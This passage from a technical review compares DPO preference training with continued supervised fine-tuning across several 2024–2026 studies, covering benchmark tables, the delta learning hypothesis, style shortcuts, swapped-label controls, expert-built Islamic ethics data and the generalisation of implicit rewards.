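The remaining objective is SFT on the chosen answers plus a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model, with a weight of 0.05 when beta is 0.1.

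Most DPO training breaks at least one of these conditions. Teams usually collect the rejected answers before training starts, so the answers stop being typical of the model as it changes. Some teams take them from another model, as the Olmo 3 team did. Others sample several answers from the model and reject the worst, which makes bad answers more common among the rejected ones than in the model's ordinary output. In each case, the push against rejected answers no longer cancels out. The weights also become unequal as training goes on, even with a small beta.

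To test the theorem, Pan and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI had built from Llama 3.1 with SFT. They took prompts that had not been used in that training, collected five answers to each, and ranked them with a reward model. They then compared continued SFT on the best answers with DPO that used the same answers as chosen and fresh samples as rejected. In a separate experiment, they ran ordinary DPO on the same starting model, with the best answers as chosen and the worst as rejected. The table combines results from the two experiments for about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback.

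| Test | Before | Continued SFT | DPO, fresh rejected answers | DPO, fixed worst answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat quality, corrected for length) | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

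On AlpacaEval, DPO with fresh rejected answers gained 24.9 points and continued SFT gained 23.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from new prompts and good new answers, which SFT could use just as well, rather than from preference training. The two methods were also close on the other four tests, as the theorem predicts.

Pan and colleagues compare continued SFT only with the fresh-sample form of DPO. Ordinary DPO did better than SFT on all five tests, although it used the same chosen answers. On TruthfulQA, SFT gained two-thirds as much as ordinary DPO. On general knowledge and following instructions, SFT gained nothing, while ordinary DPO gained about three points. DPO's advantage shrank when the rejected answers were nearly as good as the chosen ones. It then scored below SFT on AlpacaEval (33.6) and GSM8K (79.0), but stayed ahead on the other three tests.

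With a smaller set of about 4,600 prompts from Open Assistant, ordinary DPO beat SFT on four of the five tests, by at most 2.4 points. The scores are averages over three seeds, so the larger differences are less likely to be due to chance. The experiments did not include swapped labels, and the main text does not compare how much compute each arm used.

### Olmo 3: when imitation stops helping

Ettinger and colleagues found a much sharper difference between the two methods. More SFT on answers by Qwen 3 32B made their Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but DPO improved it when they paired such answers with those of the far smaller Qwen model. DPO raised 11 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 17 test scores and lowered the other six, for an average gain of 2.2 points. The largest gain was 7.3 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The largest losses were 2.0 points each on MATH, a set of competition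 problems, and IFEval.

The teacher's strength alone cannot explain this gain, because training the model only to imitate the same teacher's answers made it worse. Ettinger and colleagues think the model had already learned nearly all it could by imitation. Most of its SFT examples already contained reasoning by two other strong models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, so Qwen's answers may have offered little new.

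The average gain may be slightly too high, since the team used the same tests to choose the learning rate, the amount of preference data and the final model. Runs with swapped labels and several training seeds would strengthen the case for contrast. The six losses also matter to anyone adapting a model to one field, because the average over 17 tests can rise while the score for that field falls.

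### The delta learning hypothesis

Olmo 3's method of making preference pairs comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even if neither is better than what the model already writes. In that case, SFT on the chosen answers should be useless or harmful, while DPO should make the model better than those answers.

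The simplest test counted bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per answer, and 4.4 after SFT on answers with three headings. After DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones, it averaged 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1. The direction of change therefore depended only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. DPO also pushed the count far beyond anything in the data, which is useful only if more of the quality being trained is always better.

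Geng and colleagues then measured general quality as the average of eight standard tests. In one experiment, they removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. In another, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with its own answers as the preferred ones and answers from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B as the rejected ones.

| Model and chosen answers | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO | DPO, labels swapped |
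|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, answers by weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers by weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answers | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

Both predictions held, but DPO beat SFT mostly because SFT made the models worse. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on weaker models' answers, DPO finished 8.4 points ahead of SFT but only 0.6 points above the original model. No team would choose to train its model on answers worse than the model's own, so the realistic alternative was to stop training. Compared with stopping, DPO gained between 0.4 and 1.2 points.

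Gains were larger in a bigger experiment by Geng and colleagues. They applied DPO to Tülu 3 8B SFT, with chosen answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the average over 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The Allen Institute's own preference data, built with much stronger models and GPT-4o as judge, had raised it to 63.0. When the chosen answers came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose own average was 11.4 points below Tülu's, the average still rose by 2.1 points.

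Although Qwen 2.5 3B was weaker than Tülu on average, it led on seven of the 11 tests and scored 63.1% on MATH, twice Tülu's 31.2%. Some of the 11.4 points that Tülu gained on MATH could therefore have come from imitating a model that was better at maths. The IFEval results are better evidence that Tülu learned from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, because its score rose from 71.3% to 78.6% after DPO, while Qwen scored only 64.0%.

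Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier, which sorts points by which side of a boundary they fall on. Its accuracy depends on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one. Suppose this cosine is 0.8 for the student, 0.5 for the better teacher and 0.3 for the worse teacher. Imitating the better teacher would lower the student's cosine towards 0.5. Subtracting the worse teacher's direction from the better one's leaves a component of 0.2 in the correct direction. The student improves if 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²), or 0.072, is larger than 0.8 times the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors.

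In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so this overlap is usually close to zero. Language models learn from much of the same text and may share many errors, so the condition is less safe to assume for them than for the classifiers in the proof.

### Style as a shortcut

Taking every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from another creates a further problem, because any habit that differs between the two models then predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put a number on this. If a share p_c of the chosen answers and a share p_r of the rejected answers have some feature, the best guess from that feature alone is right with probability

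1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. DPO can then lower its loss by teaching the model to write bullet points. Adding more data from the same two models does not fix this, but mixing answers from many models helps, as long as bullet points are not also more common in the better answers.

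The preference data for OLMo 2 1B contains answers from many models, ranked by a judge. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from a single pair of models, testing several pairs. The original data raised the average score on four tests by 4.8 points, from 38.8%, while the single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 points on average. One of the pairs was Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B, the two models used to make Olmo 3's preference data.

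This conflicts with a result in Geng and colleagues' paper, where preference data from a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models raised OLMo 2 7B's scores by 4.7 to 7.7 points on tests of the same four skills. The two results came from training models of different sizes on pairs from different generators, and either difference could explain the conflict. At the least, a gap in quality between two models does not guarantee a useful preference signal.

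Comparing DPO with more SFT cannot fully rule out style as the cause of DPO's lead. SFT roughly copies the style of the chosen answers, whereas DPO can exaggerate it, as the 81 headings show. If a grader rewards the exaggerated style, DPO will beat SFT because of style rather than better answers. Length-controlled scoring corrects only for length, which is just one feature of style.

### What swapped labels can reveal

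Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) built their experiment in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* around the swapped-label control. They had Qwen 2.5 7B write five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, such as cats, acted as the judge. The chosen continuation was the one whose probability this instruction raised most, and the rejected continuation was the one whose probability it raised least. The team trained one model with these labels and another with the labels swapped, then gave both models multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal.

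In the SFT arm, one model trained on the chosen lists and the other on the rejected lists. The lists contain nothing about animals, so a consistent gap between the two models has to come from the labels. The table shows the gap on the study's own scale.

| Animal | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.2 | 13.3 | 6.6 |
| Lion | 2.3 | 13.2 | 12.1 |
| Panda | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 |

For all three animals, DPO after SFT passed on more of the judge's hidden preference than SFT alone. However, the SFT runs used at most 10,000 examples and the DPO runs up to 30,000, so part of the difference may come from the amount of data. The study did not include an SFT run with as much data as the largest DPO runs. It also measured how well a hidden preference spreads, which is only weak evidence of the quality of answers.

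In a variant of the experiment, the judge compared two lists and named the one it preferred. DPO on its labels produced a model that favoured cats more than a control model did on 82% of the questions. With the labels swapped, the model favoured cats more than the control did on every question. Something in the training other than the direction of the labels had therefore made both models favour cats. Without the swapped labels, a team could have mistaken the first result for successful transfer.

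For a medical model, the equivalent would be a DPO run that raises accuracy by five points and a run with swapped labels that raises it by six. The team would then have to look for the cause of the gain in the prompts, the answer format or the length of training. But in Geng and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B's own answers, swapping the labels turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7, as expected if the preferences matter.

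### Training on a model's own best answers

Many teams sample several answers from their own model and pair the best with the worst, which avoids the style differences that arise when the two answers come from different models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with more SFT on such pairs, after a first SFT stage. Its models take another model's activations (the internal numbers computed while processing a text) and try to reconstruct the text. A second model then answers questions about the original using only the reconstruction.

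For the comparison, the team first trained Qwen3-4B with SFT to reconstruct texts. The model then wrote eight reconstructions of each text. The team scored these on the main point, one specific detail, and names and numbers, then paired the best with the worst. They trained one copy of the model on the pairs with DPO, and gave another copy more SFT on only the better reconstruction from each pair.

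| Measure, from 0 to 1 | First SFT stage | More SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main point recovered | 0.254 | 0.257 | 0.334 |
| Detail recovered | 0.335 | 0.344 | 0.403 |
| Match of names and numbers | 0.232 | 0.245 | 0.228 |

More SFT produced only 4% of the gain that DPO did on main points and 13% on details. It did better than DPO on names and numbers, where DPO slightly lowered the score.

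Zhao and colleagues repeated the first SFT stage and DPO with five seeds. DPO's average gain was 0.089 on main points and 0.070 on details, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.009 across seeds, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement. They did not repeat the arm with more SFT, so its variation across seeds is unknown, but it would have to be very large to close the gap with DPO.

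The gain from SFT, only 0.003, is a little suspicious. The chosen reconstructions were the best of eight and clearly better than the rejected ones, so a model that had learned to write at their level should have improved by much more. Either SFT taught the model little that carried over to new texts, or the SFT arm needed more steps or a higher learning rate.

Longer outputs may also explain some of the gain. In related runs that reconstructed texts from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, the average output grew from 29 words to 41 after one round of DPO, and a longer reconstruction has more chances to contain the answer to a question. Qwen3-32B both supplied the scores for making pairs and graded the final results. A length-controlled score from a different grader and a run with swapped labels would make the gain easier to interpret.

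Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, found a similar pattern in a task closer to counselling. Their models rewrite people's explanations of bad events, for example turning "this failure proves I'm worthless" into an explanation that blames the situation. An evaluator model scored several rewrites of each text, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-8B either with DPO on these pairs or with SFT on the best rewrites.

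On a scale from 1 to 5, DPO raised the score for healthier explanations by 0.50, compared with 0.08 for SFT. The gains were 0.32 with DPO and 0.12 with SFT for avoiding exaggeration, and 0.70 and 0.15 for constructive coping. Coherence rose by 0.08 with DPO and fell by 0.19 with SFT. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to forgetting, and think DPO avoided this because its loss function keeps the model close to the reference model.

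SFT and DPO each started from a model that had not been fine-tuned on rewriting, so the experiment compares them as alternatives and does not show what DPO adds after SFT. Both methods used the same settings, which may have suited DPO better. The comparison covers one model, with no repeated seeds or swapped labels reported. It also does not correct for length, although longer rewrites can more easily include the specific, actionable steps that the coping score rewards.

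Zhou and colleagues checked whether DPO had only raised the evaluator's scores without improving the rewrites. Words such as "always" and "never", which often accompany depressive thinking, became about half as frequent. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, a domain expert preferred the DPO rewrite 84 times. These checks support the claim that DPO improved the rewrites, but they did not include the SFT model, so the rubric scores are the only evidence that DPO did better than SFT.

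### Do better answers make contrast unnecessary?

Imitating the chosen answers may be enough when they are better than what the model already writes, while contrasting them with rejected ones may help when the chosen answers are no better. That would reconcile the near-tie in Pan and colleagues' experiment with the opposite results in Olmo 3.

Geng and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the same Tülu model as Pan and colleagues. They trained it on answers from Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. SFT helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu, and it helped more as the gap grew. DPO helped even when the chosen answers came from a model weaker than Tülu. This supports the idea that a model can learn from the difference between a better and a worse answer even when imitating the better one doesn't help.

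Contrast still helped, however, even when better answers were available for SFT. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved Tülu more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues note that Tülu had already trained on answers from people and GPT-4o, which may have left SFT with less to add. Olmo 3 is an even clearer exception to the rule, because SFT on its teacher's answers did harm even though they were very probably better than Olmo's own. Qwen 3 8B, a smaller relative of the teacher, scored higher than the Olmo model on 16 of the 17 tests before DPO.

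DPO can also make a model worse when the chosen answers are excellent. Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Tülu got worse, although SFT on the largest model's answers had improved it. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during DPO. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

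The results better fit the rule that more SFT helps to the extent that the chosen answers contain something the model has not yet learned to imitate. Tülu started at 12.7 on AlpacaEval, so it had a lot left to learn about the kind of reply that scores well there, and it learned most of that from SFT. The same answers produced no measurable gain in its general knowledge. The rule is hard to apply in advance, because a team has to run the SFT arm to find out how much a model has left to learn from a set of answers.

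Under this rule, more SFT would probably have produced some of the gains reported in the specialised fields. In *Sequent-Prover*, where the accepted attempts came from a stronger teacher, continued SFT matched DPO's pass^4 with the same amount of compute. The gains on medical exam questions in Savage and colleagues' study are harder to judge. The official answers were far better than the models' own, so there was plenty left to learn, but the models had apparently stopped learning much by imitation before DPO began.

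## Do preference pairs improve answers to new questions in the same domain?

Preference pairs sometimes improve answers to new questions in the same domain, but the most careful test found only a small and uncertain gain over SFT. Savage and colleagues' clinical models gained seven or eight points on held-out exam questions after DPO, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the pairs' content from the effects of the method and longer training. A team deciding whether to pay experts for preference pairs needs to know what those particular pairs add, and a study of Islamic ethics comes closest to measuring this.

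### Turning a set of principles into training data

Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, wanted a model to answer questions in line with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Seven experts worked on the data for about a year in three teams, each led by a senior scholar. Under their framework, answers should separate facts from moral judgements, report real disagreement among scholars, and examine any assumptions built into the question, but the framework did not fix an answer to every question. Theology accounted for 42% of the questions, and the rest covered subjects such as politics, medicine and finance.

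The experts put questions to three models at once and marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept a question only if at least one model had failed it, then wrote a good answer, edited a model's answer or adopted one unchanged. This produced 2,782 SFT examples. The team also matched good answers with unacceptable ones to make 5,386 preference pairs from 2,243 source questions.

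All 2,243 source questions were also in the SFT data, and the experts had written the chosen answer in 91% of the pairs. The pairs therefore added mainly rejected answers, with few new questions or new good answers.

### Three models, all with a DPO stage

Sencar and colleagues started from a version of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, that had extra training on Arabic and English text. They trained three copies, each with SFT on nearly three million general examples and then DPO on about 190,000 general preference pairs. The baseline received only this general data. The second copy also received the experts' SFT examples, and the third received both those examples and the experts' preference pairs.

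The paper calls the second model "SFT-Only", but this model also went through the general DPO stage. Comparing it with the third model therefore shows the effect of adding the Islamic-ethics pairs to that stage, not whether DPO itself is worth doing.

Once the training data was complete, the three team leaders each wrote 50 new questions. They then compared the models' answers to all 150 without knowing which model had written which. They could prefer either answer, call a tie if both were good, or fail both.

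| Comparison | First model better | Second model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against SFT data | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against SFT data and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| SFT data against SFT data and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The SFT examples made a large difference (p < 0.001), although they were only about 0.1% of the examples in the SFT stage. Some of the second model's lead may come from length. Its answers averaged 340 words and the baseline's 152, and longer answers won more often. The judges were looking for context and explanation, which take space, so length is hard to separate from quality.

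The experts' pairs made up almost 3% of the DPO data, a far larger share, but their effect was much smaller. The model trained with them won 28.0% of judgements and the model trained without them won 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Length cannot explain this lead, since the two models' answers had almost the same average length. Against the baseline, the model trained without the pairs did slightly better, winning by 37 points compared with 33 for the model trained with them.

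Some answers also seem to have got worse. When two of the judges compared the baseline with the model trained on the pairs, they failed both answers 37 times. In 16 of these cases, the same judge preferred the model trained without the pairs to the baseline on the same question, which suggests that training on the pairs made a good answer worse. In another 18, the judge rated the baseline's answer a tie or a winner against the model trained without the pairs, which is hard to reconcile with failing it here. Inconsistent judging probably accounts for part of the apparent damage.

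### How new were the new questions?

A gain on new questions means little if those questions are close copies of the training questions. To check for close copies, Sencar and colleagues used a language model to turn each question into a vector that represents its meaning. They compared the vectors using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and has a maximum of 1. Almost any two questions score as similar with this model, so they first subtracted the average training vector from every question's vector. After that, two training questions picked at random typically scored about 0.

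The test questions were new but covered familiar topics, as if a model trained on other drug interactions were asked about lithium and ibuprofen. Their median similarity to the nearest training question was 0.45, almost as high as the median of 0.50 between training questions and their own nearest neighbours in the training set.

None of the test questions appeared word for word in the training data, but a reading by hand found six that closely rephrased a training question. Sencar and colleagues calculate that leaving these out would lower an expert-trained model's win rate by at most two points. That is correct for the 51.3% win rate, but the lead of the model trained with preference pairs could fall by more. If that model had won all 18 judgements on the six questions, leaving them out would lower its share from 28.0% to 25.0% and raise the other model's from 20.9% to 21.8%, reducing the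 lead from 7.1 points to 3.2.

Similarity to the training questions did not predict how much the SFT data helped. The first team leader's test questions had the lowest median similarity, 0.43, but the model with the SFT data beat the baseline on them by 80.0% to 6.7%. On the second leader's questions, with a median of 0.48, it won by only 33.3% to 20.7%. One reason may be that this kind of similarity mostly reflects topic. For example, asking whether a patient on lithium may take ibuprofen would score as very similar to asking whether she may take paracetamol, although the answers differ.

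### Why the judges' disagreement matters

The three judges rarely agreed about individual questions. Sencar and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, defined as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the comparison that isolates the effect of the preference pairs, kappa was 0.036, so knowing one judge's verdict on a question was almost no help in predicting another's. Two judges agreed about 30% of the time, and they would have agreed 28% of the time by chance, given how often the judges used each of the four verdicts.

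Some of the disagreement came from how often the leaders failed both answers. One did so in 29% of cases and another in less than 1%, so they would often have differed even if they had ranked the answers identically. Low agreement does not rule out a real difference between models. All three judges clearly preferred the model trained on the SFT data to the baseline, although kappa for that comparison was only 0.183.

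The second and third leaders preferred the model trained on the pairs, by 56 to 36 and 55 to 42 respectively. The first chose it 15 times and the other model 16 times. The overall lead therefore comes entirely from two people, both of whom had helped to write the framework and the training data. A different panel of experts could easily have reached a different result.

Disagreement among the judges also weakened the statistical test. Sencar and colleagues reduced the three verdicts on each question to a majority verdict, then counted only the questions that one model had won. Using one verdict per question is sound, because three opinions about the same two answers are not three separate pieces of evidence. But the judges gave three different verdicts on a quarter of the questions, so those questions had no majority and were excluded from the test.

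A test on individual votes uses more of the data. The judges named a winner 220 times, choosing the model trained on the pairs 126 times and the one trained without them 94 times. If the votes were independent and neither model was better, there would be about a 2% chance of a lead at least this large for the model trained on the pairs. Independence is usually a bad assumption for votes on the same question, but it is less unrealistic when the judges' agreement is this close to chance. The evidence suggests a small real gain, at least by these judges' assessments.

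### How many questions the test needed

Among the votes that named a winner, 57.3% went to the model with the pairs. Suppose that were also its true share of decisive questions, meaning those with a majority for one model. The number of decisive questions needed to detect such a lead is roughly

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5)]².

Here p is the true share, 1.645 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the lead. With p = 0.573, n is about 290. Small changes in p have a large effect on n, which rises to about 313 when p is exactly 0.57.

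At most 112 of the study's 150 questions could have been decisive, because the rest had no majority. The true number was probably much lower, since many majorities must have been for a tie or for failing both answers. For example, a split of 30 to 22 would give the reported p-value. With 52 decisive questions, a true share of 57.3% would produce a significant result only about 22% of the time.

A non-significant result was therefore likely even if the pairs did help. If about a third of questions are decisive, as in this example, a proper test would need more than 800 questions. Testing for such a slight improvement would take a lot of expert time, and a team might reasonably decide it isn't worth doing. The pairs themselves took little extra effort, because the experts had produced them as a by-product of writing the SFT data.

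### Describing lectures to blind students

Even when preference pairs change the answers to new questions, those answers are only as useful as the standard used to build the pairs. In *AD4EDU*, Psychias and Gao (2026) trained models to write audio descriptions, which tell blind and partially sighted students what is on a lecturer's slides. They compiled 45 rules from professional guidelines and the needs of lectures. In some preference pairs, both descriptions gave the same facts, but one broke a single rule, for instance by being too long for the pause in speech. For other pairs, a model chose the better of two descriptions based on the video clip.

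Four blind and partially sighted raters judged a separate set of 400 pairs, and their preferences did not always match the rules, especially on length. Training on pairs built from the rules could therefore teach a model to follow them without making its descriptions more useful.

### GPT-2: two labels and a few sonnets

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) used GPT-2, an old model with only 124 million parameters. In their first task, the model decided whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. They trained it on 283,011 examples and tested it on 40,430 others.

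| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

All four results lie within 0.6 points of one another. The best staged model got about 73 more of the 40,430 examples right than SFT alone. Each figure comes from one training run, and Feng and Yang picked the best pass of each run using the same examples on which they report results. They therefore rightly treat the differences as descriptive.

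The near-tie is what the mathematics predicts. There are only two labels, so the probability of the wrong one is 1 minus the probability of the right one. The DPO loss in the paper also omits the reference model, which reduces it to

−log σ(β log[P/(1 − P)]),

where P is the probability of the right label. At a beta of 1 this is exactly −log P, the SFT loss. Feng and Yang mostly used a beta of 0.2, which changes how much weight training gives to easy and hard examples but adds no information. The result says little about tasks with open-ended answers, where a rejected answer can show the model a mistake that the chosen answer does not reveal.

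In their second, open-ended task, the model read the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and wrote the other 11. Shakespeare's lines were the chosen answer and the model's own attempt was the rejected one. The score, chrF, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters the output shares with the original. The team calculated it on only 12 sonnets, all outside the training data.

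| Source of the pairs | Sonnets used for SFT | Before DPO | Best after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 pairs from sonnets already used in SFT | 131 | 41.75 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65 pairs from sonnets new to the model | About half | 41.46 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325 pairs from the same 65 new sonnets | About half | 41.46 | 41.46 | 0 |

The gain was larger when the source sonnets were new to the model, as one would expect if fresh questions make better preference pairs. But the two gains differ by only 0.09. When Feng and Yang sampled continuations from one SFT model with different seeds, the score had a standard deviation of 0.28. They also chose the best pass of DPO and included the model before DPO among the options, so the gain could not be negative.

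SFT on about half of the sonnets gave a score of 41.46, and SFT on all of them gave 41.75. The other half therefore added 0.29 points as SFT examples, compared with 0.28 as preference pairs. At this scale, the model seems to have benefited from seeing more Shakespeare in either form. Anyone who saves fresh questions for DPO should check whether SFT on them would do as well.

### More questions, or more pairs per question?

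In the third row of the sonnet table, making five times as many pairs from the same 65 sonnets removed even the small gain. This bears on whether a team that can make only a fixed number of pairs should draw them from many source questions or a few. A direct test would hold the number of pairs constant, vary the number of source questions, and test on new questions from the same domain. No published study appears to have done this for DPO, though several come close.

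*Tulu 3* (2024) reports that performance improved on several tests as the team added preference pairs that each had a different prompt. The team then added pairs without adding prompts, by combining the four existing answers to each of 64,000 prompts in more ways. Going from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs did not raise the average score, and scores fell slightly on school mathematics, reading comprehension and chat quality. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), another team sampled extra answers to existing prompts and also saw a slight decline. Both teams recommend using more varied prompts instead.

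Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, found the opposite. When they fixed the total number of answers to be ranked, fewer prompts with more answers each worked better. They trained Llama 7B with a ranking method related to DPO, and it scored 55.2 on a reward model's scale with 24,000 prompts and two answers each, compared with 57.5 with 12,000 prompts and four answers each.

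These findings are compatible. Four answers make six pairs and two make only one, so the smaller set of prompts had 72,000 possible pairs and the larger set had 24,000. More importantly, the best of four answers is usually better than the best of two. Scores from SFT on only the top answer also rose, from 54.6 to 56.1, which suggests that much of the gain came from the higher quality of the chosen answers. The extra pairs in the Tülu study recombined existing answers, so the best answer to each prompt stayed the same. Collecting extra answers to an old question seems worthwhile when they include a better answer than those already collected.

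Whether SFT has already used the source questions may also matter. *Tulu 3* compares 100,000 prompts used in SFT with 100,000 unused ones and reports slightly better results from the unused prompts. This might help explain why the Islamic-ethics pairs added so little, since all their questions came from the SFT data. But for prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, adding only prompts already used in SFT worked better than adding a mixture of used and unused ones.

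Adding more pairs from a domain does not reliably improve results in that domain either. The Tülu team made three sets of pairs aimed at particular skills. The pairs for following precise instructions improved scores on the matching test, but those for mathematics and programming did not improve scores on their tests and slightly lowered the overall average. While building a later set of models, Ettinger and colleagues varied the mixture of prompts within a budget of 100,000 pairs. A larger share of programming prompts lowered the programming scores. That experiment did hold the number of pairs fixed, but it varied which domains the prompts came from, not how many different questions represented each domain.

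Which questions are used may matter as much as how many. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, ranked the prompts in UltraFeedback by how much a model's preferences varied across pairs of answers. Training on the 10% with the most variation gave better results than training on the whole collection. They explain that a prompt whose answers all seem about equally good can produce only small updates. *AIR* (2025) seems to find the reverse, that DPO works better on prompts whose answers received similar scores. The first study measured a model's preferences between pairs of answers, while *AIR* used scores for single answers, so neither result gives a safe rule for picking questions in a new field.

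The Islamic-ethics data would suit the missing experiment well. It averages 2.4 pairs per question, so a team could train one model on a single pair from each of the 2,243 questions and another on the same number of pairs from about 930 of them. If the first model did clearly better on new questions, that would be good evidence that a variety of questions matters more than extra comparisons per question.

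## Do the gains carry over to other domains?

DPO's gains can carry over to another domain, but they vary so much between models and tasks that a team cannot count on them. In the study that tested this most directly, DPO on summaries of Reddit posts probably raised one model's score on news summaries by 22 percentage points over SFT alone. A second model gained less than three points on news summaries, and it lost almost seven points in the new domain when the task was answering practical questions. The study did not compare DPO with continued SFT, so extra training may explain part of the gains. It also dealt with everyday writing, where domains differ less than medicine and law do.

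### What researchers had found by 2024

Early evidence came from training against a separate reward model. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning guided by the reward model. They then gave it news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with ones written by people. The model did better after PPO than after SFT alone on both Reddit posts and news. Across the study's summarisation and instruction-following tests, PPO's advantage tended to grow as the test prompts became less like the training prompts. PPO also made repeated answers to the same prompt much more alike.

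Kirk and colleagues did not test DPO, whose implicit reward can rank two answers much as a separate reward model does. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on three preference collections and measured how often each reward ranked the preferred answer first. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training collection. On pairs from other collections, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, though the implicit reward's accuracy was only 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most. The implicit reward was also less accurate in a controlled test that trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries, with the same people labelling both.

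Weaker judging leads to smaller gains when a team uses the implicit reward to label new training pairs. Lin and colleagues did this with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose score on AlpacaEval had risen from 5.9% to 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds of DPO raised the score to 13.9% when a separate reward model labelled the pairs, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) states more broadly that DPO trades generalisation for simplicity. Ranking results do not support such a broad conclusion, because a model can rank unfamiliar answers poorly and still write better answers than it did before DPO.

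### Why the implicit reward misjudges new wordings

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on the probabilities of particular tokens. Training that makes "Yes" more likely may leave the probability of "Absolutely" unchanged or even lower it. A separate reward model instead turns the whole answer into a vector and calculates a score from it. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so what the model learns about one applies to the other.

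To test this, the team trained four small models on prompts that asked whether they agreed with a statement. The chosen answers always expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the team paraphrased the answers, the reward model still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit reward got only about 2% right. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the implicit reward rank disagreement above agreement when the wording was new.

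Im and Li prove that DPO can rank answers to new questions correctly, but their proof assumes that the answers themselves appeared in training. Razin and colleagues prove that if answers are one token long and training doesn't change the model's internal representations, the difference in implicit reward between two unseen answers never changes, and accuracy stays at 50%.

With ordinary preference data, the weakness appeared on new wordings but not on new subjects. The table shows average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback.

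| Test pairs | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |

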